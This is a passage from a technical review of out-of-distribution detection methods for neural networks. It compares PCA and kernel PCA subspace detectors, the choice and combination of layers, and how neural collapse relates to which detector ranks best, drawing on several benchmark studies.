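| Layer and OOD set | PCA residual | Gaussian inside the PCA subspace | Kernel PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, SVHN | 48.5% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
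| Middle, LSUN | 65.2% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| Earliest, SVHN | 77.2% | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Earliest, LSUN | 95.3% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

Kernel PCA is 23 points better than the PCA residual on average, but only two points better than the Gaussian in the flat subspace. Most of its apparent advantage at these layers therefore comes from comparing it with the PCA residual, which measures a feature's distance from the subspace but not its position within it.

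Kernel PCA's advantage over PCA also shrinks when each model uses its best layer. On the ResNet-18, PCA reaches 96.7% on SVHN at the latest layer, and kernel PCA reaches 98.5% at the earliest. The gap is 1.8 points, compared with 44 at the middle layer. Across all six pairs of datasets, kernel PCA leads by an average of 1.2 points when each model uses its best layer. These figures are for the layers with the best test results, so both models would do somewhat worse in practice.

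The ResNet-18's middle layer is a poor choice even with kernel PCA. The softmax baseline reaches an AUROC of 93.4% on SVHN and 94.0% on LSUN, higher than either subspace model at that layer. Early layers are much more useful on the Wide-ResNet, where PCA at the second-earliest layer reaches 93.2% on SVHN, compared with 74.3% for the softmax baseline.

### The opposite result on ImageNet-1K

These experiments suggest using PCA at late layers, but Fang and colleagues found a large advantage for kernel PCA at the penultimate layer of an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

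| Difference | Ndiour and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Effect on the gain from kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 or 100 | 1,000 on ImageNet-1K | Partly tested |
| Fitting | One subspace for each class | One subspace for all classes | Not tested |
| Feature length | No normalisation | Normalisation before the Gaussian kernel | Tested, and explains most of the gain |
| Reconstruction error | Distance to the pre-image | Distance in the mapped space | Not tested |
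| Data used for tuning | Tiny ImageNet | The OOD sets in the benchmark | Not tested |

A detector that only normalises feature length still fits a flat subspace, so most of the ImageNet-1K gain is consistent with the finding that flat models work well at late layers. It is still unclear why the plain residual worked so well without normalisation at the latest layer of the CIFAR-10 network.

The number of classes alone doesn't explain the rest. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the Gaussian kernel also improved Fang and colleagues' detector on average, although it made SVHN harder to detect. The SVHN result matches the layer comparison above, where PCA also did better at the latest layer. Part of the disagreement between the two teams may therefore come from their choice of OOD data.

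Per-class fitting is another plausible cause. A curved model can follow separate clusters, but this helps less if each class already has its own flat subspace. Testing this would require fitting both the flat and curved models to the same features, once per class and once with all classes together.

### Choosing a single layer

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, argued against using the penultimate layer for OOD detection. Training pushes its features into separate clusters for each class, and OOD vectors can fall between the clusters. They found that at a suitable earlier layer, the ID vectors formed one compact group with the OOD vectors outside it.

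Their detector is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the training data. With a Gaussian kernel $k$, its OOD score has the form

$$s(h) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(h_i, h)$$

where training chooses the constant $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i$. Inputs close to heavily weighted training vectors get low scores. The boundary can curve, so this is a nonlinear detector, but it doesn't fit a subspace.

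Abdelzad and colleagues trained an SVM on ID data at each layer, measured its errors on the ID test set and one OOD dataset, and kept the layer with the fewest errors. Training the SVMs requires no OOD images, but choosing the layer does. In a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer was best with each of four OOD sets. When they trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100, the ninth was best. In a VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections, the best layer for CIFAR-10 was the second convolutional layer.

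Detection at these layers was much better than with softmax. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-44, FPR95 fell from 36.2% to 7.9% for Tiny ImageNet and from 21.2% to 4.4% for SVHN.

#### Different layers for different images

Later work found that the best layer can depend on the OOD dataset. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attached one-class SVMs to many layers of each network. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the fifth layer was best for detecting SVHN and the last layer for LSUN. SVMs at early layers mostly detected images with unusual colours and textures, while those at late layers detected unfamiliar objects and scenes.

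The resizing of test images may explain why the two studies disagree. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work, including that of Abdelzad and colleagues, shrank OOD images by linear interpolation, which leaves strong artefacts. Early layers respond to fine texture, so they are well placed to detect such artefacts. When Wang and colleagues shrank the images with Lanczos interpolation, a more careful method, the selected-layer detector did much worse:

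| OOD set (VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10) | AUROC in the 2019 paper | AUROC in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 98.2% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.9% | 87.1% |
| SVHN | 97.3% | 91.7% |

SVHN images are already the right size, so they have no resizing artefacts that could explain the third row. But the 2022 experiment used iSUN to choose the layer, and without the artefacts in iSUN it might have chosen a later layer that suited SVHN less well. Neither study isolates the effect of resizing, so this explanation is uncertain. The same uncertainty applies to the layer-by-layer comparison of PCA and kernel PCA, because its LSUN images were also resized.

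Performance doesn't rise or fall steadily from layer to layer in the VGG-16. The next table lists AUROC for individual layers on a mixture of five OOD sets: LSUN, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, Textures, and a synthetic set of single-colour images.

| Training data | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.2% | 89.6% | 83.9% | 66.0% | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
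| CIFAR-100 | 51.9% | 83.7% | 79.7% | 72.4% | 62.7% | 37.8% | 73.5% |

With CIFAR-100, moving from layer 12 to layer 13 raises AUROC by 36 points, so choosing a layer by its approximate depth is risky. The high scores at layer 3 are partly due to the choice of OOD data, since three of the five sets differ from the training images mainly in simple properties such as colour and texture.

In *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the best layer varied even more between OOD sets. They used 25,331 photographs of eight skin conditions as ID data and chose the layer separately for each OOD set, based on how well detectors at each layer performed on it. In one DenseNet, the choice ranged from layer 3 to layer 74.

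Both extremes came from images of healthy skin. The set that needed layer 3 was cropped from lesion-free areas of the original skin photographs, while the set that needed layer 74 came from social networks. Similar content can therefore need very different layers. When no OOD data are available, Huang and colleagues suggest reusing the layers they found, but this only helps someone who knows which OOD set the new inputs will resemble.

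#### When a score changes direction

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) applied the energy formula to every layer of several networks, replacing the logits with that layer's outputs. At some layers, OOD images had lower energy than ID images, the reverse of what the detector assumes. This can happen because energy falls when the outputs grow, and training gives ID images large logits for their correct classes but doesn't directly enlarge their outputs at earlier layers. High-contrast OOD images, for example, could therefore produce larger outputs than ID images at those layers.

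A reversed score can still be informative, but only if the detector's designer knows the sign in advance, and ID data alone can't reveal it. Guglielmo and Masana used labelled OOD data to choose both the best hidden layer and its sign, so their results are an upper limit on what the method can do with one layer:

| ID data | Network | Near, logits | Near, best hidden layer | Far, logits | Far, best hidden layer |
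|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.6% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.9% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 79.0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | EfficientNet-B7 | 65.2% | 85.2% | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 62.9% | 74.1% | 78.7% | 88.4% |

Across three types of network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the best hidden layer beat the logits in all six far-OOD comparisons but in only one of six near-OOD comparisons. Near-OOD images in these tests resemble the training images in style, so the differences that separate them probably appear only once the network has combined simple features into objects. But on ImageNet-1K, hidden layers also beat the logits on near-OOD data.

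Hidden layers were especially good at detecting altered versions of the training images. The best hidden layer beat the logits for all 19 kinds of alteration to CIFAR-10 images, raising AUROC from 56.5% to 83.0% for changes in brightness and from 84.4% to 99.7% for Gaussian noise. This sensitivity is useful for finding a faulty camera, but it produces false alarms if the altered images still count as ID.

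#### Choosing with unlabelled data

Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, also found that the choice of layer strongly affected detection in satellite images. Their method, TARDIS, needs unlabelled images from the place where the model will run. It clusters the feature vectors of these images with those of known ID images, and labels a cluster OOD if it contains few ID vectors. It then trains a logistic regression on these labels, using features from one layer.

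TARDIS needs no labelled OOD data, but its unlabelled collection must include the kinds of OOD image that the detector will meet. Ekim and colleagues report an average AUROC of 95% when one class of land use was missing from training. But their ten individual results average 87.5%, ranging from 56% for highways to 100% for seas and lakes, so the published average can't support their claim that TARDIS matches the best existing detectors.

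Results also depend on how a detector summarises each layer. Ekim and colleagues got the best results from the largest value in each channel, while Wang and colleagues did best with the average over the whole image. Comparing layers with only one of these methods may therefore underrate some layers.

### Combining scores from several layers

If different layers detect different images, a detector could use several layers at once. A simple model shows when this should help. Suppose two layers give scores with a standard deviation of 1 on both ID and OOD inputs. OOD inputs score $d_1$ higher on average at the first layer and $d_2$ higher at the second, and the two scores have a correlation of $c$ within each group. The gap between the average scores, measured in standard deviations, is then

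$$d = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2(1 + c)}}$$

If the scores follow normal distributions, a gap of $d$ gives an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d_1 = 1$, the first layer alone has an AUROC of 76.0%. The effect of averaging depends on the second layer:

| Second layer | $d_2$ | Correlation $c$ | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, with independent errors | 1 | 0 | 84.1% |
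| Equally good, with similar errors | 1 | 0.9 | 76.6% |
| Uninformative | 0 | 0 | 69.1% |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 | 50.0% |

Averaging helps most when both layers are informative and make different errors. Adding a poor layer can make detection worse, and a layer that ranks ID and OOD inputs in reverse can completely cancel a good one. For subspace detectors, the residuals first need a common scale, because feature vectors at different layers have different lengths. One way is to standardise each layer's residuals on held-out ID data, as Shin and Kim did with their two scores.

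#### Weights learned from OOD examples

Lee and colleagues combined Mahalanobis distances $M_l$ from different layers with a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = \sum_l w_l M_l(x)$$

Lee and colleagues learned a weight for each layer by logistic regression on ID and OOD examples. The regression can ignore an uninformative layer by giving it a weight near zero and correct a reversed layer by giving it a negative weight. But Abdelzad and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues fitted a new regression for each OOD dataset, which biases the detector towards that dataset. When Lee and colleagues replaced the OOD examples with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead the classifier, detection got worse.

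Ndiour and colleagues suggested combining their layer scores with the same kind of regression, but they published results for each layer separately. The comparison of PCA and kernel PCA therefore doesn't show whether a nonlinear model still helps once a linear detector can use several layers.

#### Taking the highest score

The combined detector of Wang and colleagues, LA-OOD, needs no real OOD examples. It takes the highest score from any layer:

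$$s(x) = \max_l s_l(x)$$

With this method, one layer can flag an image even if all the others accept it. The method sets the kernel widths using artificial outliers, made by shifting in-distribution feature vectors. It also adjusts the network's weights while training the SVMs, so it changes the classifier.

On the mixture of five OOD sets, taking the highest score across layers gave an AUROC of 93.7% with CIFAR-10 as training data, compared with 91.6% for the best single layer. With CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 85.3%, compared with 83.7%. This method does not require knowing which layer is best.

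Taking the maximum also increases the risk of false alarms, since an ID image only needs to look unusual at one layer. With 13 independent detectors that each flag 5% of ID images, 49% of ID images would trigger at least one alarm. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each detector could flag only 0.4%. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually related, so the actual increase is smaller, but it may help explain LA-OOD's weak results on LSUN. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC on LSUN was 65.3% for LA-OOD and 75.6% for softmax.

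The single-colour images also raise LA-OOD's average. On the same network, LA-OOD averaged 83.4% over all five OOD sets, compared with 76.8% for ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input to sharpen the softmax score. Without the single-colour set, LA-OOD averaged 79.3% and ODIN 80.5%. LA-OOD's advantage over ODIN on this network therefore depends on images that a simple check of the pixels could detect.

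#### Treating the layer scores as a new vector

Guglielmo and Masana collected the energies from all layers in one vector per image and looked for unusual vectors. They tried the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and the reconstruction error of a small autoencoder, using only ID data for reference. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, none of the three beat the logits on average:

| Score | Near OOD, AUROC | Far OOD, AUROC |
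|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| All layers, autoencoder | 81.8% | 86.2% |
| Best hidden layer, chosen with OOD labels | 90.3% | 96.0% |

The Mahalanobis version beat the logits on SVHN, 94.3% to 91.8%, but dropped to 63.7% on Places365, where the logits reached 89.3%. The last row shows that the hidden layers contained useful information, but these methods couldn't find it reliably without OOD examples.

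With CIFAR-10, training hidden layers to separate ID images from sample outliers raised far-OOD AUROC from 84.9% to 98.5%, but classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%.

Results for text are more encouraging. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, found that the last layer of a text encoder was rarely the best for detection. They combined scores from all layers, using no OOD examples, and came close to the performance of the best single layer. Their tests included classifiers with up to 77 classes.

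#### Selecting a few layers

A detector can also combine a few layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven families of image model, including CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised vision transformers, with ImageNet-1K as ID data. They passed features from each intermediate layer through the model's final stage and used the resulting confidence as a score. For CLIP, this score measures how closely the image features match the text features of the best-fitting class name.

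Single intermediate layers rarely beat the last one. Exceptions included an early layer of a CLIP ResNet-50 and the third layer of DINOv2, which had a lower FPR95. But each model's final stage learned to work with last-layer features, which puts earlier layers at a disadvantage. Fitting a subspace directly to each layer's features might change the ranking.

Averages of several layers often did better. The method considers combinations of up to five layers, always including the last, and computes the average confidence for a set of unlabelled ID images. It sorts these values into a histogram with shares $p_b$ and selects the combination with the lowest entropy:

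$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

Low entropy means that ID images receive similar scores, which doesn't guarantee good detection. A method that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy and an AUROC of 50%. In tests, random combinations of layers did about as well on average as those chosen by entropy, but their results varied much more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining layers, while the entropy rule makes a bad combination less likely.

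The benefit also depended strongly on the network. The following results are averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures:

| CLIP network | Last layer, FPR95 | Selected layers, FPR95 | Last layer, AUROC | Selected layers, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% | 89.9% | 93.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% | 90.8% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 45.2% | 41.6% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.2% | 37.1% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

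Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute the gains to the smaller CLIP transformers having layers that contain different information but often agree on the most likely class. The larger ViT-L/14 has less stable predictions across its layers and gained almost nothing. Supervised vision transformers also changed little, while DINOv2 improved less reliably than CLIP.

Selecting layers using ID data can also worsen detection on a particular OOD set. With the ViT-B/16, FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN. On two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, combining layers raised average AUROC from 68.1% to 75.7%. It added little computation because the network calculates the intermediate features anyway. Average time per image on the ViT-B/16 rose from 218 to 225 milliseconds.

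The methods for choosing or combining layers differ in the data they need besides ID images:

| Method | How it uses layers | OOD examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abdelzad and colleagues | Chooses one layer for each network and ID dataset | One labelled OOD set |
| Huang and colleagues | Chooses one layer for each OOD set | Labelled examples from each OOD set |
| Guglielmo and Masana, best hidden layer | Chooses one layer and its sign | Labels for the test data |
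| TARDIS | Uses features from one chosen layer | Unlabelled data that include OOD images |
| Lee and colleagues | Learns a weight for each layer | Labelled OOD or adversarial examples |
| LA-OOD | Takes the highest score | None, but uses artificial outliers |
| Guglielmo and Masana, all layers | Looks for unusual combinations of scores | None |
| Darrin and colleagues | Combines scores from all layers | None |
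| Meza De la Jara and colleagues | Averages a few selected layers | None |

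## Matching the subspace model to the network and its training

Two networks with the same classes can have very different arrangements of penultimate-layer features, and a detector that works well on one may work badly on the other. Researchers often describe this difference by the degree of neural collapse, a regular arrangement of features that classifiers approach when training continues after they classify every training example correctly.

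### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described the arrangement in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. As training continues, four things happen together:

1. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
3. The classifier's weight vectors become proportional to these centred means.
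4. The classifier increasingly just picks the class whose mean is nearest.

If all classes have the same number of examples, the number of classes $C$ determines the angle. Let $v_c$ be a vector of length one in the direction of the centred mean of class $c$, and let $\beta$ be the cosine between any two of them. Centred means add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_{c} v_c \Big\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\beta, \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

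A squared length can't be negative, so no set of equal angles could spread the means farther apart. The resulting shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame. *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective* (2024) gives its formula, with one class mean in each column:

$$S = \alpha \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\; P \left( I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \right)$$

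The columns of the bracketed matrix are $C$ perpendicular unit vectors with their average subtracted. The matrix $P$ maps them into the feature space without changing lengths or angles, and $\alpha$ is the length of each mean.

#### The picture with three classes

With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/2 and the angle is 120°, so the means form an equilateral triangle. If each mean has length 1, they can lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). After complete collapse, every training vector equals one of these three means. The variance is then 1/2 in each of two directions and zero in all others, so PCA needs only two directions even if the vectors have 512 entries. With $C$ classes, it needs $C - 1$ directions, which is nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet-1K.

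The next table adds a third direction, perpendicular to the triangle, and compares three scores. The kernel PCA error uses a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma = 1$ and two directions.

| Feature vector | PCA residual | Distance to nearest class mean | Kernel PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), a corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1), above a corner | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| (0, 0, 0), the centre | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |

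When each of the three classes has shrunk to a point, the points form a triangle. The PCA residual does not flag an input at the centre of this triangle, even though the input resembles none of the classes. Kernel PCA does flag it, but there is no curved surface left to model, and the distance to the nearest class mean detects the same input much more simply.

Real networks do not collapse completely. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree, beginning before training error reaches zero. Ndiour and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, needed 29 directions to capture 99.5% of the variance at the latest layer they tested. Complete collapse would require only nine, so some variation within classes remained.

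#### Collapse and generalisation

Collapse is a poor explanation of why networks work on new data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. They concluded that collapse is mainly a product of optimisation and can harm some kinds of generalisation. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which collapse appeared even when the training labels were random. Because a network can only memorise random labels, collapse doesn't show that it has learned something general.

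The gap between training and test features matters more for a detector than the theory does. A subspace fitted to collapsed training vectors can be too tight for new ID images, which then have larger residuals than the training images.

Collapse may still help detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, in which Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) varied the degree of collapse during training. Stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made the features less useful for classifying data from other distributions.

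### Which detectors suit which networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether the arrangement of the features predicts which detector will work. They compared 22 scores on 280 convolutional networks (VGG-13) and 40 vision transformers (ViTs). The VGG-13 networks were trained from random weights, while the ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Most of the networks came from FD-Shifts, an earlier benchmark. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

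They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. For the three CIFAR versions, the near sets were Tiny ImageNet and another CIFAR dataset, the mid sets were iSUN, LSUN and SVHN, and the far sets were Places365 and Textures. They tuned every detector on ID validation images alone. The earlier kernel PCA results came from detectors tuned on the same OOD sets used to test them, so this removes one doubt about those results.

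#### The metric and the rank tests

Their main metric is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Suppose a detector accepts inputs one at a time, starting with the lowest OOD score. Coverage is the share of all inputs accepted so far, and generalised risk is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and failures. AUGRC averages this risk as coverage rises from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

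In the OOD tests, every OOD input counts as a failure, and the ID inputs include only those that the network classified correctly. If OOD inputs make up a share $\pi$ of the test, AUGRC depends on AUROC in a simple way:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{\pi^2}{2} + \pi(1-\pi)(1 - \text{AUROC})$$

The two metrics therefore rank detectors identically on any one test set. The published figures are multiplied by 1,000. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, a perfect detector scores 125, and one unit corresponds to 0.4 percentage points of AUROC. One unit corresponds to a larger difference in AUROC when the numbers are unequal.

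For each test, the benchmark ranks the scores from best to worst. A Friedman test checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and Conover's test then compares them in pairs. The top group contains the leading scores whose average ranks don't differ significantly.

#### Results

Several of the leading scores on the VGG-13 depend on the classifier's weights. CTM is the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class's weight vector. fDBD is the feature vector's average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, divided by its distance from the training mean. NNGuide multiplies the energy by a measure of similarity to training images that the network classifies with high confidence. pNML, one of the leading scores on the ViT, estimates how easily the last layer could change to fit the new input to any label, and it tends to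 be high for vectors outside the main ID directions.

| Network | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Fine-tuned ViT | No clear leader; PCA error and ViM appear in some top groups | Kernel PCA error | Plain residual, ViM, pNML |

Kernel PCA's error was in the top group for three of the four ID datasets at mid distance, and it was the only member for CIFAR-100. The pairwise tests do not correct for the large number of comparisons. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier added a correction, the average top group on OOD data grew from 2.8 members to 5.0, but kernel PCA kept its place. It is therefore safer to conclude that kernel PCA is among the best detectors at mid distance than to conclude that the other detectors are not.

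Kernel PCA was the best detector in 22% of the individual ViT tests. The plain residual was best in 18%, ViM in 11% and the length-corrected PCA error in 5%, so detectors based on a flat subspace were together best more often. Kernel PCA's advantage is mainly at mid distance, where the CIFAR tests include the resized LSUN images, which have obvious artefacts.

The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because its kernel detector normalises feature length and uses the least confident training images as landmarks. Both steps helped in Fang and colleagues' experiments. A flat subspace fitted to the same normalised vectors would have been a fairer comparison.

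### How far collapse explains the difference

The two kinds of network differ most in how well the classifier's weights align with the class means. If the columns of $M$ are the centred class means, the benchmark measures this with

$$D = \left\lVert \frac{W^\top}{\lVert W \rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M \rVert_F} \right\rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2a$$

where $a$ is the cosine between the two matrices when each is written out as one long vector. This self-duality measure is 0 for perfect alignment and 2 when the matrices are perpendicular. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViT, which means cosines of about 0.94 to 0.98 and 0.37 to 0.57. Variation within classes, measured relative to the differences between class means, was also larger in the ViT:

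| ID data | VGG-13, variation within classes | ViT, variation within classes | VGG-13, self-duality | ViT, self-duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0081 | 0.0120 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 0.0095 | 0.0152 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0079 | 0.0124 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0021 | 0.0372 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

Misalignment harms a score such as CTM. If a class's weight vector doesn't point towards the class's features, even an ordinary ID image has a low cosine. A subspace fitted to the features avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the weights. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also suggest that a fine-tuned ViT keeps directions from pretraining that its new task hardly uses. An OOD image can vary along those directions, which increases its residual. They treat this explanation as exploratory, and it doesn't require the ID features to lie on a curved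 surface.

#### The correlation with detector rankings

To test the link more broadly, they measured collapse in each network in eight ways. For every pair of networks of the same type, they compared the difference in collapse with the difference in how the detectors ranked. The correlation was 0.70 for the ViTs. For the VGG-13, it was 0.63 and 0.62 with two of the training methods and 0.37 with the third, Deep Gamblers, which gives the network an option to abstain.

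The correlation could arise because better-trained networks are more collapsed and also work best with different detectors. Controlling for performance on ID data lowered it only to between 0.32 and 0.59. But additionally controlling for the ID dataset and the learning rate lowered the ViT correlation to 0.09, which is consistent with chance. The 40 ViTs therefore offer little evidence that collapse itself determines the ranking, rather than the dataset and the training settings.

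The training method matters for a fixed architecture. Among VGG-13 networks with the same ID data, pairs whose training methods differed more in collapse measurements also differed more in their top groups. Turning dropout (a common way to reduce overfitting) on or off had no such effect. Training with Deep Gamblers brought the Mahalanobis distance and the plain residual into some far-OOD top groups, where CTM and fDBD otherwise led.

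### Projection filtering

A subspace can also help a detector that doesn't use reconstruction error. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier project the feature vector onto a PCA subspace, discard the residual, and apply another score to what remains. They call this projection filtering. The global version uses one subspace for all classes, so it replaces $h$ with the usual PCA reconstruction $\hat h$. The predicted-class version uses the mean and subspace of the class that the network predicts:

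$$\hat h_{c} = \mu_{c} + U_{c} U_{c}^\top (h - \mu_{c})$$

The table lists the average improvement in AUGRC in units of 0.001. Negative values mean that filtering made detection worse. The GradNorm score, in the second row, multiplies the size of the features by how far the class probabilities are from uniform.

| Score | VGG-13, global | VGG-13, predicted class | ViT, global | ViT, predicted class |
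|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | +24.1 | +18.7 | −3.6 | −20.0 |
| GradNorm | +0.6 | +1.1 | +4.9 | +5.9 |
| CTM | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| fDBD | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −3.5 |
| Energy | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

On the VGG-13, the global version helped the scores based on distance and angle. In a strongly collapsed network, one subspace with few directions describes the ID features well, so filtering hardly changes them. An OOD vector loses the part outside the subspace and moves closer to the overall mean, so it looks less like any particular class. The Mahalanobis distance gained far more than the other scores, probably because filtering removes the directions with very small variance, which otherwise get large and unreliable weights. The gains for CTM and fDBD were consistent but tiny, equivalent to roughly 0.1 percentage points of AUROC in a balanced test.

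The ViT results are less uniform. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that a global subspace still contains leftovers from pretraining and variation from every class, while the predicted class's subspace removes more of both. GradNorm gained most from the predicted-class version, which fits this argument, but the same version made the Mahalanobis distance, CTM and fDBD much worse.

The formula suggests that the losses occur because predicted-class filtering moves every vector towards the mean of its predicted class, which can make an OOD vector look ID. If a class has shrunk to a point, filtering replaces every input predicted to be in that class with the class mean, so no later score can separate the ID inputs from the OOD ones. The published explanation for GradNorm's gain is that filtering moves OOD vectors towards the origin. That explanation can't be complete, because the formula adds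 the class mean back.

#### Separate subspaces for PCA and kernel PCA

The reconstruction errors behave differently because they measure the part of the features that filtering discards. For PCA, replacing the global subspace with the predicted class's own subspace improved AUGRC by 38.6 units on the VGG-13, which is equivalent to at least 15 percentage points of AUROC. AUGRC improved in all 32 comparisons. On the ViT, it improved by 11.6 units, with improvements in 26 of 32 comparisons, and PCA's error was in three top groups instead of one.

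Kernel PCA did not improve significantly with the same change on either network. One would expect this if much of a curved model's advantage over a global flat one comes from following separate class clusters. The result also supports per-class fitting as one reason Ndiour and colleagues saw less benefit from kernel PCA at late layers than Fang and colleagues did. For a classifier with labelled training data, per-class PCA is worth trying before kernel PCA.

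### Rankings on ImageNet-1K

The ranking changed again when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 pretrained ImageNet-1K classifiers, including ResNets, ViTs and ConvNeXts, on eight OOD sets. The Mahalanobis distance with length normalisation was the best detector in 34% of the individual tests. NCI, which combines feature length with the angle between the feature vector and the predicted class's weights, was best in 17%. Kernel PCA was best in 0.3%.

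This contrasts sharply with the fine-tuned ViTs on small datasets, where kernel PCA performed best most often. Alignment can't fully explain the difference. The median self-duality of the ImageNet model families ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, between the values for the VGG-13 and the fine-tuned ViTs, and the normalised Mahalanobis distance was also the best single choice for the eight ImageNet ViTs. The number of classes may matter, since a global subspace for 1,000 classes has to include many directions that separate the class means. The kernel detector was also at a disadvantage, because each detector was fitted to only 100 images per class and the kernel detector's results on ImageNet-1K varied noticeably with the choice of those images.

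Fang and colleagues had found a similar weakness on their ImageNet-1K ViT, where each kernel detector had a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance. Together, the results suggest that knowing the type of network is not enough to decide whether a nonlinear model is worthwhile.

#### Choosing a detector from collapse measurements

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also trained a simple model on the VGG-13 results to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new network from the eight collapse measures, without OOD data for that network. The next table shows the average gap in AUGRC between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all those tested. The predicted and random shortlists each contained about eight detectors. The last column shows the results of always using the single detector with the smallest average gap, which they chose from a smaller set of candidates for the ResNet-18.

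| Networks and OOD data | Shortlist from collapse | Random shortlist | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 (CTM) |
| ResNet-18, mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 (CTM) |
| ResNet-18, far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 (CTM) |
| Fine-tuned ViT, all | 3.01 | 2.08 | 7.51 (kernel PCA) |
| ImageNet-1K models, all | 1.05 | 1.25 | 4.64 (NNGuide) |

The method worked on the ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on the same ID datasets and with the same methods as the VGG-13. On the fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist did better. On ImageNet-1K, the shortlist from collapse contained the best detector in 57% of tests, compared with an expected 37% for a random shortlist, but the difference in the average gap could be due to chance. A random group of eight usually includes a detector close to the best.

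Even the ResNet-18 figures overstate the practical benefit, because they are based on always picking the best detector on the shortlist, which is hard to do without OOD examples.

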